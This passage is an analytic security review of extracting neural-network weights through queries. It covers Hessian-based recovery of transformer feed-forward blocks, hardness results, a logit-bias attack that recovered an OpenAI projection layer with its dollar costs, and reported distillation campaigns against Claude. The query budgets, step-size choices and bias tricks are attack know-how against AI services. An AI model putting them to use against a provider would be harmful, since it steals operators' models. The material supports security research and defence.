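Mondelli and Montanari study a more natural case, with normally distributed inputs and random weight vectors that have length one and an average close to zero. The networks have no biases, every output weight is 1, and the activation function is a cubic polynomial without a square term, g(z) = p + qz + rz³. They argue that if the number of neurons is between d^(3/2) and d², where d is the number of inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can fit a network of this form that predicts the outputs better than always guessing their average. For 50 inputs, this range is about 350 to 2,500 neurons, although the theorem applies only in the limit of large d.

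The theorem rests on an unproved conjecture about the tensor

T = w_1^⊗3 + ... + w_m^⊗3.

According to the conjecture, when m is larger than d^(3/2), no polynomial-time algorithm given T can find even one vector noticeably aligned with any weight vector. The evidence is that the best known algorithms stop working at about that number of random vectors.

Mondelli and Montanari first prove that a copy can't predict well in this setting unless some of its weight vectors are aligned with true ones. They then show that anyone who has T can calculate the network's outputs. An algorithm that learned the weights from outputs could therefore decompose T, which would contradict the conjecture.

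### What choosing the inputs adds

The second part of the proof doesn't depend on how the inputs arise. Take g(z) = z³ and the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The distinct entries of T are T_111 = 1.216, T_112 = 0.288, T_122 = 0.384 and T_222 = 0.512. At the input (1, 2), the network outputs 1³ + 2.2³ = 11.648. The tensor gives the same number:

1.216 + 3(0.288)(2) + 3(0.384)(4) + 0.512(8) = 11.648.

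If g also has a linear term, the calculation requires the sum of the weight vectors, which can be computed from T. Each vector has length one, so T_111 + T_122 equals 1 + 0.6, the first entry of the sum.

T determines the output of a cubic network at every input, so querying the network gives no information about its weights that isn't already in T. If the conjecture is true, queries don't make the weights any easier to compute.

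For a cubic activation function, the Hessian at x is a weighted sum of the d slices of T, so at most d Hessians can be linearly independent. With d = 50 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the subspace power method needs 1,000 independent Hessians, but only 50 are available.

Most other activation functions don't have this limitation. With g(z) = z⁴, neuron j's coefficient in the Hessian is 12(w_j·x)², and Hessians at different inputs can span all 1,000 dimensions. Tanh networks also have enough independent Hessians, and the theorem of Fornasier, Klock and colleagues explicitly excludes cubic activation functions. Their experiment recovered 1,000 tanh neurons with 50 inputs, well inside the range conjectured to be hard for the cubic. This result is consistent with the conjecture, but it doesn't prove that the tanh case is always easy, because Fornasier, Klock and colleagues don't bound the running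 time when m exceeds d.

Mondelli and Montanari also ran stochastic gradient descent on networks with activation function tanh(5z/2) and 50 inputs, using 5 million random samples. Learning became harder as the number of neurons increased from 50 to 350 to 2,500, and the copies predicted well only when their weights were accurate. These results fit their theory, but they cover only one training method on random samples, so they don't establish a limit for methods that use queries.

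### Random samples and chosen inputs

For ReLU networks, the advantage of choosing inputs is much clearer. Like Awasthi and colleagues, Diakonikolas and Kane average the outputs multiplied by Hermite polynomials, but they use tensors of every even order up to a multiple of m. They use these tensors to find a small subspace that contains nearly all of the function's variation, then fit a polynomial within it. The result is a polynomial rather than a one-hidden-layer network, so it doesn't give the weights.

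The method needs many queries because it uses high-order tensors. With 64 inputs, a tensor of order 10 has about 620 billion distinct entries. By contrast, the output of a ReLU network with ten neurons normally has ten kinks and eleven straight pieces along a line through the input space. If the kinks are well separated, someone who can choose the inputs can measure the gradient on each piece with 65 queries, or 715 in total, plus the queries needed to find the pieces.

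The lower bound of Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues nearly matches this upper bound, so algorithms that only average products of the output and functions of the input can't do much better. These include tensor methods and gradient descent on the squared error.

The gap between samples and queries is proved only for a restricted class of algorithms, and others might do better. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) leave open whether one-hidden-layer ReLU networks can be learned in polynomial time from normally distributed samples, even when all output weights are positive. When the inputs can be chosen, the algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka learns these networks in polynomial time for any output weights.

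### Networks with more hidden layers

The main results of Chen, Gollakota and colleagues are about learning ReLU networks with two hidden layers from random samples. They prove that some of these networks are too hard for any algorithm that uses the samples only through averages, even if it can average any bounded function of the input and output. They also show that if a problem called learning with rounding is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such networks from samples.

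Neither result covers chosen inputs. One of their constructions starts from a parity function, which depends on a secret subset of the inputs. Roughly, the network outputs a positive number if an odd number of the inputs in the subset are positive, and zero otherwise. With 64 inputs there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible subsets, and averages over random inputs reveal almost nothing about which is the right one. An outsider who chooses the inputs can test whether an input belongs to the subset by making it positive and the other 63 negative. Repeating this for each input reveals the whole subset in 64 queries. In the construction based on learning with rounding, the outsider can also work out the secret numbers by varying one input at a time.

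A separate theorem in the same paper does cover queries, but for deeper networks. It uses pseudorandom functions, which contain a secret key and look random to anyone without it, even someone who can choose the inputs. If a ReLU network with L hidden layers can compute such a function, then some networks with L + 2 hidden layers are impossible to learn from queries in polynomial time. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in cryptography, four hidden layers are enough, so the result applies to networks with six. Under another common assumption, learning with errors, the result holds for some fixed number of layers that the paper doesn't specify.

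When the learner can choose the inputs, no general algorithm or comparable hardness result is known for networks with two to five hidden layers. Daniely and Granot's algorithm covers many, but not all, networks with two hidden layers. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues connect the remaining gap to an old open question about how few layers a circuit needs to compute a pseudorandom function.

The successful attacks on deeper ReLU networks are consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that some networks are hard to learn. Its proof constructs those networks around a function designed to hide its key.

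## Does the method work on trained networks and on layers inside deeper ones?

Fornasier, Klock and colleagues tested their method on random tanh networks whose weight vectors were incoherent by design. Training doesn't guarantee such weights, and in most networks in use the hidden layer sits between other layers. Two papers from 2026 test trained layers. Hasan and Vassilev, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Michigan Technological University, trained small image classifiers and attacked one layer at a time. Shi and Fu attacked layers taken from published language models. In both papers the attacker queries the layer directly, bypassing the rest of the network.

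### Blocks of a small vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of transformer blocks. Each transformer block has an attention layer, which mixes information between patches, and a feed-forward block, which processes every vector separately. The feed-forward block is a network with one hidden layer and several outputs.

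Hasan and Vassilev trained six such models on CIFAR-10, three with GELU and three with SiLU. The models classify 78 to 80 percent of the test images correctly. Each model has four feed-forward blocks, and each block has 64 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 64 outputs, for a total of 16,576 parameters per block. The attack usually targets the last block.

With twice as many neurons as inputs, simultaneous diagonalization can't separate them. The subspace power method needs at least 128 independent Hessians, but one stencil gives at most 64, one per output. Hasan and Vassilev use only 16, all calculated from a single stencil of 8,193 queries, and fit them together:

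H_t ≈ c_t1 u_1u_1^T + ... + c_tm u_mu_m^T, for t = 1, ..., 16.

The 128 unit vectors u_j are the same in every Hessian, and only the coefficients c_tj differ. The fit starts from random directions and finds the best coefficients for them by ridge regression. Gradient descent then adjusts directions and coefficients together to reduce the squared error, with each direction rescaled to length one after every step. Because the search can get stuck, the method runs it from three random starts and keeps the result with the smallest error, which the attacker can compute without knowing the true weights.

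### How many Hessians the fit needs

A count of unknowns shows why 16 Hessians could be enough for 128 neurons. A unit vector with 64 entries has 63 free numbers, so the directions have 128 · 63 = 8,064 unknowns. Each Hessian adds 128 unknown coefficients and 2,080 equations, one for each distinct entry. Four Hessians give 8,320 equations for 8,576 unknowns, and five give 10,400 for 8,704. The fit therefore needs at least five Hessians, though the count doesn't prove that five are enough.

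The table shows recovery for one model of each kind. The condition numbers, averaged over three models, measure how much the fit can magnify small errors in the Hessians.

| Hessians | GELU: mean cosine | GELU: above 0.90 | GELU: condition number | SiLU: mean cosine | SiLU: above 0.90 | SiLU: condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0% | none | 0.52 | 0% | none |
| 8 | 0.84 | 66% | 90 | 0.75 | 36% | 196 |
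| 16 | 0.92 | 87% | 26 | 0.94 | 92% | 45 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 88% | 16 | 0.96 | 95% | 23 |

With four Hessians, no recovered direction had a cosine above 0.90 with the true direction it was paired with, although the fitted matrices matched the measured ones well. Four Hessians give fewer equations than unknowns, so many wrong sets of directions fit the data. A small fitting error is evidence that the directions are right only when there are enough Hessians.

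Hasan and Vassilev got the condition numbers by calculating how the Hessians respond to small changes in the true directions and coefficients. With eight or more Hessians, every small change affected them in all six models, so no other solution lies right next to the true one. But with only eight, some changes affected the Hessians so weakly that measurement errors can easily hide the effect. Going from eight to 16 Hessians cut the condition number by a factor of more than three. The test doesn't rule out other solutions further away, where a search from a random start may end up.

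Conditioning alone doesn't explain how well the attack works on these blocks. Hasan and Vassilev connect SiLU's higher condition numbers with slightly lower recovery, which matches their results with eight Hessians. But in their main results, which use 16, SiLU scored higher than GELU.

### How accurate the directions are

Across three models for each activation, the mean absolute cosine was 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU. The share of directions with an absolute cosine above 0.90 was 86.7 percent for GELU and 91.1 percent for SiLU. Results varied little between models. The attack also worked on all four blocks of one GELU model, with mean cosines from 0.89 to 0.94.

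A cosine of 0.90 is still an angle of 26 degrees. The estimates are good for most weight directions but far less accurate than those from the ReLU attacks, which recovered a trained layer to about nine decimals.

Finite differences cause little of this error. When Hasan and Vassilev used exact Hessians from one GELU model instead of finite-difference estimates, the mean cosine rose only from 0.920 to 0.934, and the share above 0.90 didn't change. The true directions would fit exact Hessians perfectly, but the best fit found still had an error of about 5 percent of the Hessians' typical size. A small penalty on large coefficients may explain part of this gap. The rest arose because the search stopped before it reached the true solution, so a better search might recover more from the same queries.

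Measuring at a single input may also reduce accuracy, because some neurons have almost no curvature there. Hasan and Vassilev suggest adding stencils at other inputs for these neurons. Each stencil takes 8,193 queries.

### Copies built from the directions

Hasan and Vassilev built a working copy of a block by keeping the recovered directions fixed and fitting everything else to 12,000 further queries. The inputs were vectors that real images produce at that point in the network, so the attacker needs a supply of such vectors. The fitted lengths can be negative, so the fit also determines the unknown signs.

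They then replaced the true block in the original classifier with the copy. The modified classifier gave the same label as the original for 92.8 percent of test images with GELU and 95.0 percent with SiLU. Accuracy fell by 1.24 percentage points with GELU and 0.57 with SiLU.

These figures are for a classifier in which only one of four feed-forward blocks is a copy. A residual connection carries each vector around the block and adds it to the block's output, so part of the signal never passes through the copy. Hasan and Vassilev don't compare the result with a block trained from scratch on the same 12,000 queries, or with one fitted around random directions. The test therefore shows that a copy can be built on the recovered directions, but not how much they helped. Individual neurons matched less closely than the labels did, with an average correlation between the activations of paired neurons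 of 0.71 for GELU and 0.81 for SiLU.

### Rounding and noise

Hasan and Vassilev also tested whether less precise outputs stop the attack on one GELU model. They either rounded every output to four decimals or added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001. At their usual step of h = 0.01, the mean cosine fell to 0.33 in both cases. Random directions would give about the same value, because the best pairing of 128 random vectors with 128 others in 64 dimensions always has some similarity by chance.

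Longer steps restored most of the accuracy. The table also gives the typical error that rounding or noise causes in a mixed entry of one output's Hessian. For rounding, this assumes the errors at the four corners are independent.

| Step h | Rounding: typical error | Rounding: mean cosine | Noise: typical error | Noise: mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
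| 0.10 | 0.0014 | 0.69 | 0.005 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.0004 | 0.91 | 0.0013 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.0002 | 0.92 | 0.0006 | 0.91 |

For both rounding and noise, an error near 0.005 gives a cosine of about 0.4, one near 0.0013 gives about 0.7, and one below 0.0006 gives more than 0.9. Noise needs a longer step than rounding only because it is typically about three and a half times larger. Truncation error grows with the step h but doesn't seem to matter yet at h = 0.30.

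The best-step formula agrees with this once we allow for small weights. Almost all entries of the Hessian are mixed, and for these the best step is (3 tau/M)^(1/4), where M is the bound on the fourth derivatives. For outputs rounded to four decimals, M = 1 would give a step of 0.11, at which the attack reached only 0.69. But M is probably far below 1 in these blocks, because each fourth derivative contains a product of four entries of a weight vector, and in a unit vector with 64 entries a typical product is about 1/4,000. A best step of 0.30 would correspond to M ≈ 0.02. Hasan and Vassilev tried no step longer than 0.30, so the true optimum may be longer.

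The same calculation suggests that to bring the typical error down to 0.0006, an attacker would need a step of about 0.5 if outputs are rounded to three decimals and about 1.6 if they are rounded to two. Whether truncation error stays small at such steps is untested.

An attacker doesn't know the true directions, so Hasan and Vassilev propose choosing the step with the smallest fitting error. That rule would have picked h = 0.30 here, but the fitting error doesn't fall steadily as the step grows. With rounding, it was 0.11 at h = 0.01, rose to 0.19 at 0.05 and then dropped to 0.005 at 0.30. An attacker comparing only the two shortest steps would have concluded that longer steps increase the error. Trying all five steps takes 40,965 queries.

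### Normalisation before the block

Residual connections don't change the Hessian. If the attacker sees x plus the block's output, the added x is linear, so its second derivative is zero. The attacker can also subtract x from the output.

Normalisation layers are a bigger problem. Before each feed-forward block, many transformers apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then usually applies a learned scale and shift. Hasan and Vassilev avoid the problem by inserting their queries after this step.

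An attacker who can only send queries through the normalisation measures a different Hessian. By the chain rule, this Hessian has two parts. The first still consists of rank-one terms, but with each weight vector w_j replaced by J^T w_j, where J is the matrix of first derivatives of the normalisation. The second comes from the curvature of the normalisation itself.

Suppose a block returns the first of its three inputs, so its own Hessian is zero. At x = (1, 0, −1), the normalised vector is (1.22, 0, −1.22). Its first entry has a second derivative of −0.31 with respect to x_1, so the attacker would measure curvature even though the block has none.

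Normalisation also removes information. Adding the same number to every entry of x, or multiplying x by a positive number, leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so the attacker can't move the block's input in two of its d dimensions. If the learned scales are all equal, the component of w_j along (1, 1, ..., 1) affects the output only through the bias, and the attacker can't recover it. Hasan and Vassilev note that an attack that chooses inputs before the normalisation would have to separate the two sources of curvature, but they don't attempt it.

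### Gated blocks in language models

Many current language models use gated feed-forward blocks. Without biases, neuron j of such a block contributes

a_j g(w_j·x)(u_j·x),

where w_j is the gate vector and u_j the value vector. Hasan and Vassilev leave these blocks to future work, and Shi and Fu attack them.

The product makes the Hessian more complicated. The neuron's contribution is now

a_j [g''(w_j·x)(u_j·x) w_jw_j^T + g'(w_j·x)(w_ju_j^T + u_jw_j^T)].

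The gate vector still has its own rank-one term, but there is also a cross term, which normally has rank two. No term contains u_j alone. With w = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), every such contribution has the form

[p q]
[q 0].

Its determinant is −q², so it has rank one only if q = 0, which leaves a multiple of ww^T. Up to scale, ww^T is therefore the only rank-one matrix in the span of this neuron's Hessians, and it gives the gate direction w. Shi and Fu use the same idea for thousands of neurons. They estimate the span of the Hessians, which has up to 2m dimensions for m neurons, and search it for rank-one matrices. They don't prove that sums over many neurons create no false rank-one matrices, and treat the search as an empirical step.

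The remaining parameters come from pairs of outputs at x and −x. For SiLU, half the difference between the outputs doesn't depend on the signs of the gate vectors, so it can determine their lengths before the signs are known. For very small inputs, a neuron's part of this difference depends on c²C, where c is the length of the gate vector and C combines the value vector with the output weights. For very large inputs, it depends on cC. For example, if the two measurements gave 12 and 4, c would be 12/4 = 3 and C would be 4/3. Half the sum of the outputs then gives the signs. A bias would break this method, because replacing x with −x would no longer just flip the sign of the neuron's input.

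Shi and Fu tested blocks from six published models, some with only part of their inputs and outputs. The error, measured on random inputs, is the length of the difference between the copy's output and the true output, divided by the length of the true output.

| Model | Arithmetic | Neurons | Inputs and outputs covered | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | 64-bit | 3,072 | all 1,024 inputs, 128 outputs | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
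| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 64-bit | 8,192 | 256 inputs, 128 outputs | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | 64-bit | 6,912 | all 1,152 inputs and outputs | 0.5% |
| T5-v1.1-small, one layer | 32-bit | 1,024 | 192 inputs, 512 outputs | 0.3% |
| AMD-Llama-135M, one layer | 32-bit, less precise multiplication | 2,048 | 192 inputs, 768 outputs | 0.9% |
| Kshana-170M, one layer | 16-bit (FP16) | 1,536 | 192 inputs, 576 outputs | 0.9% |
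| Qwen3-0.6B, one layer | 16-bit (BF16) | 3,072 | 192 inputs, 512 outputs | 4.6% |

Trained weights evidently don't prevent recovery when outputs are very accurate. In the Llama test, each of the 8,192 recovered gate directions had a cosine of at least 0.9999 with the true one. That is far better than the vision transformer results, but Shi and Fu used far more data. Their basic attack measures Hessians at 64 inputs instead of one and takes about 9.9 million queries for 192 input coordinates. Their formula measures each mixed entry twice, so the usual four-corner stencil would have needed about half as many queries for the Hessians.

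Measuring full Hessians for all 1,024 inputs would have taken 268 million queries. Shi and Fu instead recovered the weights for 192 inputs first, then added up to 192 more at a time. Each time they added inputs, they measured only products of the Hessian with chosen vectors, which take 4n queries each for n inputs. The whole procedure took 28.5 million queries for three of the six Qwen layers, or about four queries per recovered weight.

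The 64-bit tests don't match how these models normally run. The published weights are 16-bit, and Shi and Fu converted them so the block could compute and return its outputs in 64 bits. When they ran the first Qwen layer in BF16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits, the median gate cosine was still 0.9999, but the worst was 0.05. Only 2.2 percent of the recovered weights matched the stored ones exactly. The worst cosines were also low for Kshana (0.04) and AMD-Llama (0.26), while the T5 layer had none below 0.99. The models differ in size and activation function too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of precision.

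In a separate test to isolate the effect of output precision, Shi and Fu ran one Qwen layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded only its final outputs. The median error was 0.8 percent with 32-bit outputs, 1.9 percent with FP16 and 8.0 percent with BF16. As in the vision transformers, coarser outputs required longer steps, from 0.003 for 64-bit outputs to 0.3 for 32-bit and 5 for BF16. With BF16, they also had to loosen the criterion for accepting directions, and they found only 2,975 candidates for the 3,072 neurons.

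### What a second hidden layer does to the Hessian

An attacker who can query only the whole network measures Hessians that mix several layers. Fornasier and colleagues worked out the form of this mixture for two hidden layers in their 2019 paper. Consider one neuron of the second layer, with activation function h and weights b_1, ..., b_m on the outputs of the first layer. Its Hessian is

h'(s)[b_1 g''(w_1·x) w_1w_1^T + ... + b_m g''(w_m·x) w_mw_m^T] + h''(s) vv^T,

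where s is the neuron's input and

v = b_1 g'(w_1·x) w_1 + ... + b_m g'(w_m·x) w_m.

The first-layer weight vectors appear in rank-one terms as before, but their coefficients now also depend on the second layer. The new term vv^T also has rank one. Fornasier and colleagues call v an entangled weight because it combines the weights of both layers.

For example, take the network

f(x) = tanh(tanh(x_1) + 2 tanh(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2) + 0.5).

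Its first-layer weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). At x = 0 the second derivative of tanh is 0, so the first-layer terms vanish. The slope of tanh there is 1, so v = (1, 0) + 2(0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). The Hessian at that point is −0.73 vv^T, and an attacker who assumed a single hidden layer would report one neuron in a direction that matches neither weight vector.

The entangled weight also changes with the input. At (1, 0), the slopes of the two inner tanh functions fall to 0.42 and 0.71, and v turns by 6 degrees to (1.27, 1.14). The Hessians of a deep network therefore don't all lie in one fixed m-dimensional space, unlike those of a network with one hidden layer.

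Fornasier and colleagues deal with this by measuring all Hessians near a single input, where each entangled weight is nearly constant. The Hessians then lie close to a space spanned by one rank-one matrix for each neuron in both layers. But if the inputs are too close together, the Hessians become almost identical and no longer span this space, so the attacker has to choose a spacing that balances the two effects.

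An attacker who knows both kinds of vector can easily separate the layers. In the example, writing (2.2, 1.6) as a combination of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) gives the coefficients 1 and 2, which are the second-layer weights. At other inputs, the coefficients are the weights multiplied by the unknown slopes, so the attacker still has to find one scaling factor per first-layer neuron.

### What has been proved for deeper networks

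Fiedler and colleagues extended this approach to any number of layers. The Hessian is still a sum of rank-one terms, one for each neuron, and a neuron in layer 3 contributes a vector that combines the weights of layers 1 to 3. Their full procedure has four steps, and the evidence for these steps differs:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Estimate the space of Hessians near one input | proved, if the Hessians vary enough |
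| Find the entangled weights with the subspace power method | stability proved for incoherent entangled weights |
| Decide which layer each one belongs to | heuristic, complete for at most three layers |
| Fit the scaling factors and biases by gradient descent | tested only |

The guarantee for the first step is weaker for two hidden layers than for one. The bound of Fornasier and colleagues contains an error term that doesn't vanish with more samples, because the Hessians don't spread evenly around the space. For inputs drawn from the unit sphere, this term scales as √(m_2 log(m_1)/m_1), where m_1 and m_2 are the widths of the two layers. For widths of 1,000 and 10, this is 0.26 before constants. Fornasier and colleagues consider the bound pessimistic compared with their experiments.

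Fiedler and colleagues find the first layer by measuring more Hessians far from the original input and looking for the directions that still appear, because the first layer's weight vectors don't depend on the input. They find the last layer by leaving out one output at a time, which removes the entangled weight of that output's neuron from the Hessians but keeps those of earlier layers. In a three-layer network, the remaining weights must belong to the middle layer. With four layers, this process of elimination can't tell the two middle layers apart.

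A network with 50 inputs and layers of 50, 50 and 10 neurons has 5,610 parameters, but only about 300 numbers remain to be fitted once the entangled weights are known. Fiedler and colleagues prove that these numbers and the entangled weights determine the network, but only if the entangled weights within each layer are linearly independent. This restricts the result to networks in which no layer is wider than the one before it, counting the input as a layer. It therefore excludes the feed-forward blocks of transformers, which widen from 64 inputs to 128 neurons in the vision transformers and from 1,024 to 3,072 in Qwen3-0.6B.

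Fiedler and colleagues ran their experiments on random tanh networks, not trained ones. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, they found every entangled weight with high probability in networks of two, three and four layers with fewer than about 1,000 neurons in total. This limit grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs times the number of outputs. These tests used exact Hessians. Tests of the complete procedure used finite differences and gave much more accurate copies of the networks than ordinary training on a similar number of queries, but for networks with more than three layers, they supplied the correct layer of each neuron.

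Another way to handle deeper networks is to recover one layer at a time, as the attacks on deep ReLU networks do. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extends these attacks to a broad class of activation functions. According to Shi and Fu, it covers networks that alternate linear maps with functions such as GELU and SiLU, and analyses the sign ambiguity that these functions create. As in deep ReLU networks, adding a linear function to the copy can't make up for a wrong sign. The attack doesn't cover gated blocks, because they multiply two functions of the input.

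None of these results covers a complete transformer. Besides feed-forward blocks, a transformer has attention layers, normalisation and residual connections, and its users see only the final output. Shi and Fu identify the missing step as working out a single block's outputs from the model's final outputs.

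## How much does this threaten deployed models?

The attacks on transformer blocks worked because the attacker could send any vector directly to one block and read its raw outputs. Users of public language-model services can only send text through the whole model and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few words.

### What a public service reveals

The conditions that Hasan and Vassilev assumed for their vision transformers differ from those of a typical language-model service in almost every respect:

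| | Block attack | Public language-model service |
|---|---|---|
| Input | any vector of 64 real numbers | text |
| Output | all 64 raw outputs of the block | text, sometimes with probabilities for a few words |
| Precision | about four decimals in the hardest tests | often 16-bit arithmetic or less, and answers that vary |
| Layers between input and output | one hidden layer | dozens, with attention and normalisation |
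| What the attacker knows | width, activation function and position of the block | often none of these |

The main obstacle is the input, which an attacker must change in small steps to compute finite differences. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each one. Replacing a token swaps its vector for another one in the table, and that change is too large. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) calls finite differences intractable for this reason. Services that accept images allow smaller changes, because a user can change the brightness of one pixel by one level out of 256. But the change still passes through the whole model before the user sees an answer.

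The output also contains little information. *Extraction meets Distillation* points out that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, which is about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000. The vision transformer block returned 64 numbers per query, or 2,048 bits if each number has 32 bits. These are upper limits and don't determine how many queries recovery takes. But text, like any other label, gives the attacker no slope to measure. Many services also pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different text.

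Even an attacker who could choose real-valued inputs and see exact final outputs would measure a Hessian that combines the effects of all the layers, and the known methods for separating layers don't cover complete transformers.

### The number of queries at full size

Language models are also much wider than the vision transformers. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, for example, has d = 4,096. At this width, one centred Hessian takes

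2 · 4,096² + 1 = 33,554,433 queries,

even with direct access to the block. The one-sided formula takes 8,394,753 but is less accurate.

These numbers are large but not prohibitive. Each query returns 4,096 outputs, so one stencil gives up to 4,096 Hessians. Suppose the block is ungated and has 16,384 neurons, four times as many as inputs. By the earlier count of equations and unknowns, the fit needs at least nine Hessians, far fewer than one stencil supplies. The block has about 134 million weights, so the attacker would need one query for every four weights. At eight bytes per number, the responses would take up 1.1 terabytes. A model with 32 such blocks would take about 1.07 billion queries.

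Whether the fit would succeed at this size is much less certain. The directions alone have 67 million unknowns, compared with 8,064 in the vision transformers, where the search already stopped short of the true solution. Many language models also have gated blocks, which need a different attack.

### Where access comes closer

Hasan and Vassilev name two settings in which someone might have direct access to a block. In split inference, one machine computes the first layers and sends the resulting vectors to a second machine, which runs the rest. Whoever controls the first machine can send any vector, so the inputs don't have to come from tokens. But the second machine usually runs many layers, so the method applies directly only if that machine runs a single feed-forward block or also returns that block's output. The other setting is a modular system, in which users can call parts of the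 model separately. Hasan and Vassilev don't identify a commercial service that exposes a block in either way. An operator could also reject vectors outside the normal range, and the attacker would have to fit the whole stencil inside that range.

Some companies add private layers to a public model. Zanella-Béguelin and co-authors (2021) recovered the private final layer of a model built on a public text encoder. The attacker can run the encoder and so knows every vector that enters the private part. But if that part had a hidden layer with a smooth activation, the attacker couldn't freely choose the points of a finite-difference stencil, because only some vectors correspond to a text.

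Small models that return a price or a risk score fit the attack better. For a network with 20 inputs and 15 hidden neurons, two centred Hessians take only 1,602 queries. The attack can still fail, though. Inputs such as a person's age or number of loans may accept only whole numbers, which rules out small steps. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 is as coarse as an output between 0 and 1 given to two decimals, for which the best error bound on a second derivative was 0.08. Many scoring models are decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps and have no useful derivatives.

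### What queries have revealed about real services

The first well-known extractions from prediction services targeted similarly small models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) showed that these services can reveal enough to build close copies of several types of model.

Logistic regression is the simplest case, and its weights are easy to recover. The model calculates z = w·x + b and returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Anyone who sees p can calculate z as ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a service returns 0.269 at (0, 0), 0.731 at (1, 0) and 0.5 at (0, 1). The values of z are then −1, 1 and 0, so the bias is −1 and the weight vector is (2, 1). A logistic regression model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, and neural networks take many more. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2016 attack on simple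 networks at around 100 queries per parameter. That attack also needs the output probabilities.

Carlini and his co-authors were the first to extract exact parameters from a large commercial language model. A language model's last step multiplies a hidden vector by a projection matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden vector has far fewer entries than there are tokens, so the scores can't vary independently. The attack uses this dependence among the scores instead of derivatives.

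Suppose the hidden vector is (p, q) and a vocabulary of three tokens has the scores p, q and p + q. The third score is always the sum of the first two, so an outsider who collects the scores for many prompts gets a matrix of rank 2 and learns that the hidden vector has two entries. The outsider can also recover the projection matrix from these scores, but only up to a change of coordinates, because a model with hidden vector (2p, q) and half the weights on its first entry would give the same scores.

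With real models, Carlini and colleagues counted the singular values that were too large to be rounding error. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width, once they had sent more than 2,048 prompts.

No commercial service was known to return the scores of all tokens. But OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to any token's score. Suppose the most likely token has score 5 and another has score −2. A bias of 10 raises the second score to 8, so both tokens appear in the top five, and their log-probabilities differ by 8 − 5 = 3. Subtracting the bias gives −7, the difference between the original scores. Each query can compare four other tokens with the most likely token in this way.

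The costs were low:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the test and confirmed the widths. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the nonlinear layers before it.

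### Copying behaviour through text

A competitor can also copy what a model does without learning its parameters, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. The answers can be text alone, and the copy can have a different architecture. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones but usually forbid competitors from distilling those models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its language model, Claude. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) gives the figures for each company. Anthropic made further accusations in a June letter to two US senators, which eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes, and in a September threat report. The September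 figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Accusation | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | weeks to months | over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | weeks to months | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | weeks to months | over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
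| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | June to July | over 3.4 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice. According to Anthropic, the accounts in the later campaign added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Alibaba then used these records to train its Qwen models.

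The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and says that their campaigns since late 2024 have also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok. The report says that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

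Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and its figures measure use of Claude rather than what the companies gained from it. Some of the exchanges had other purposes. Infobae reports that Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them the answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the companies' gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News by publication.

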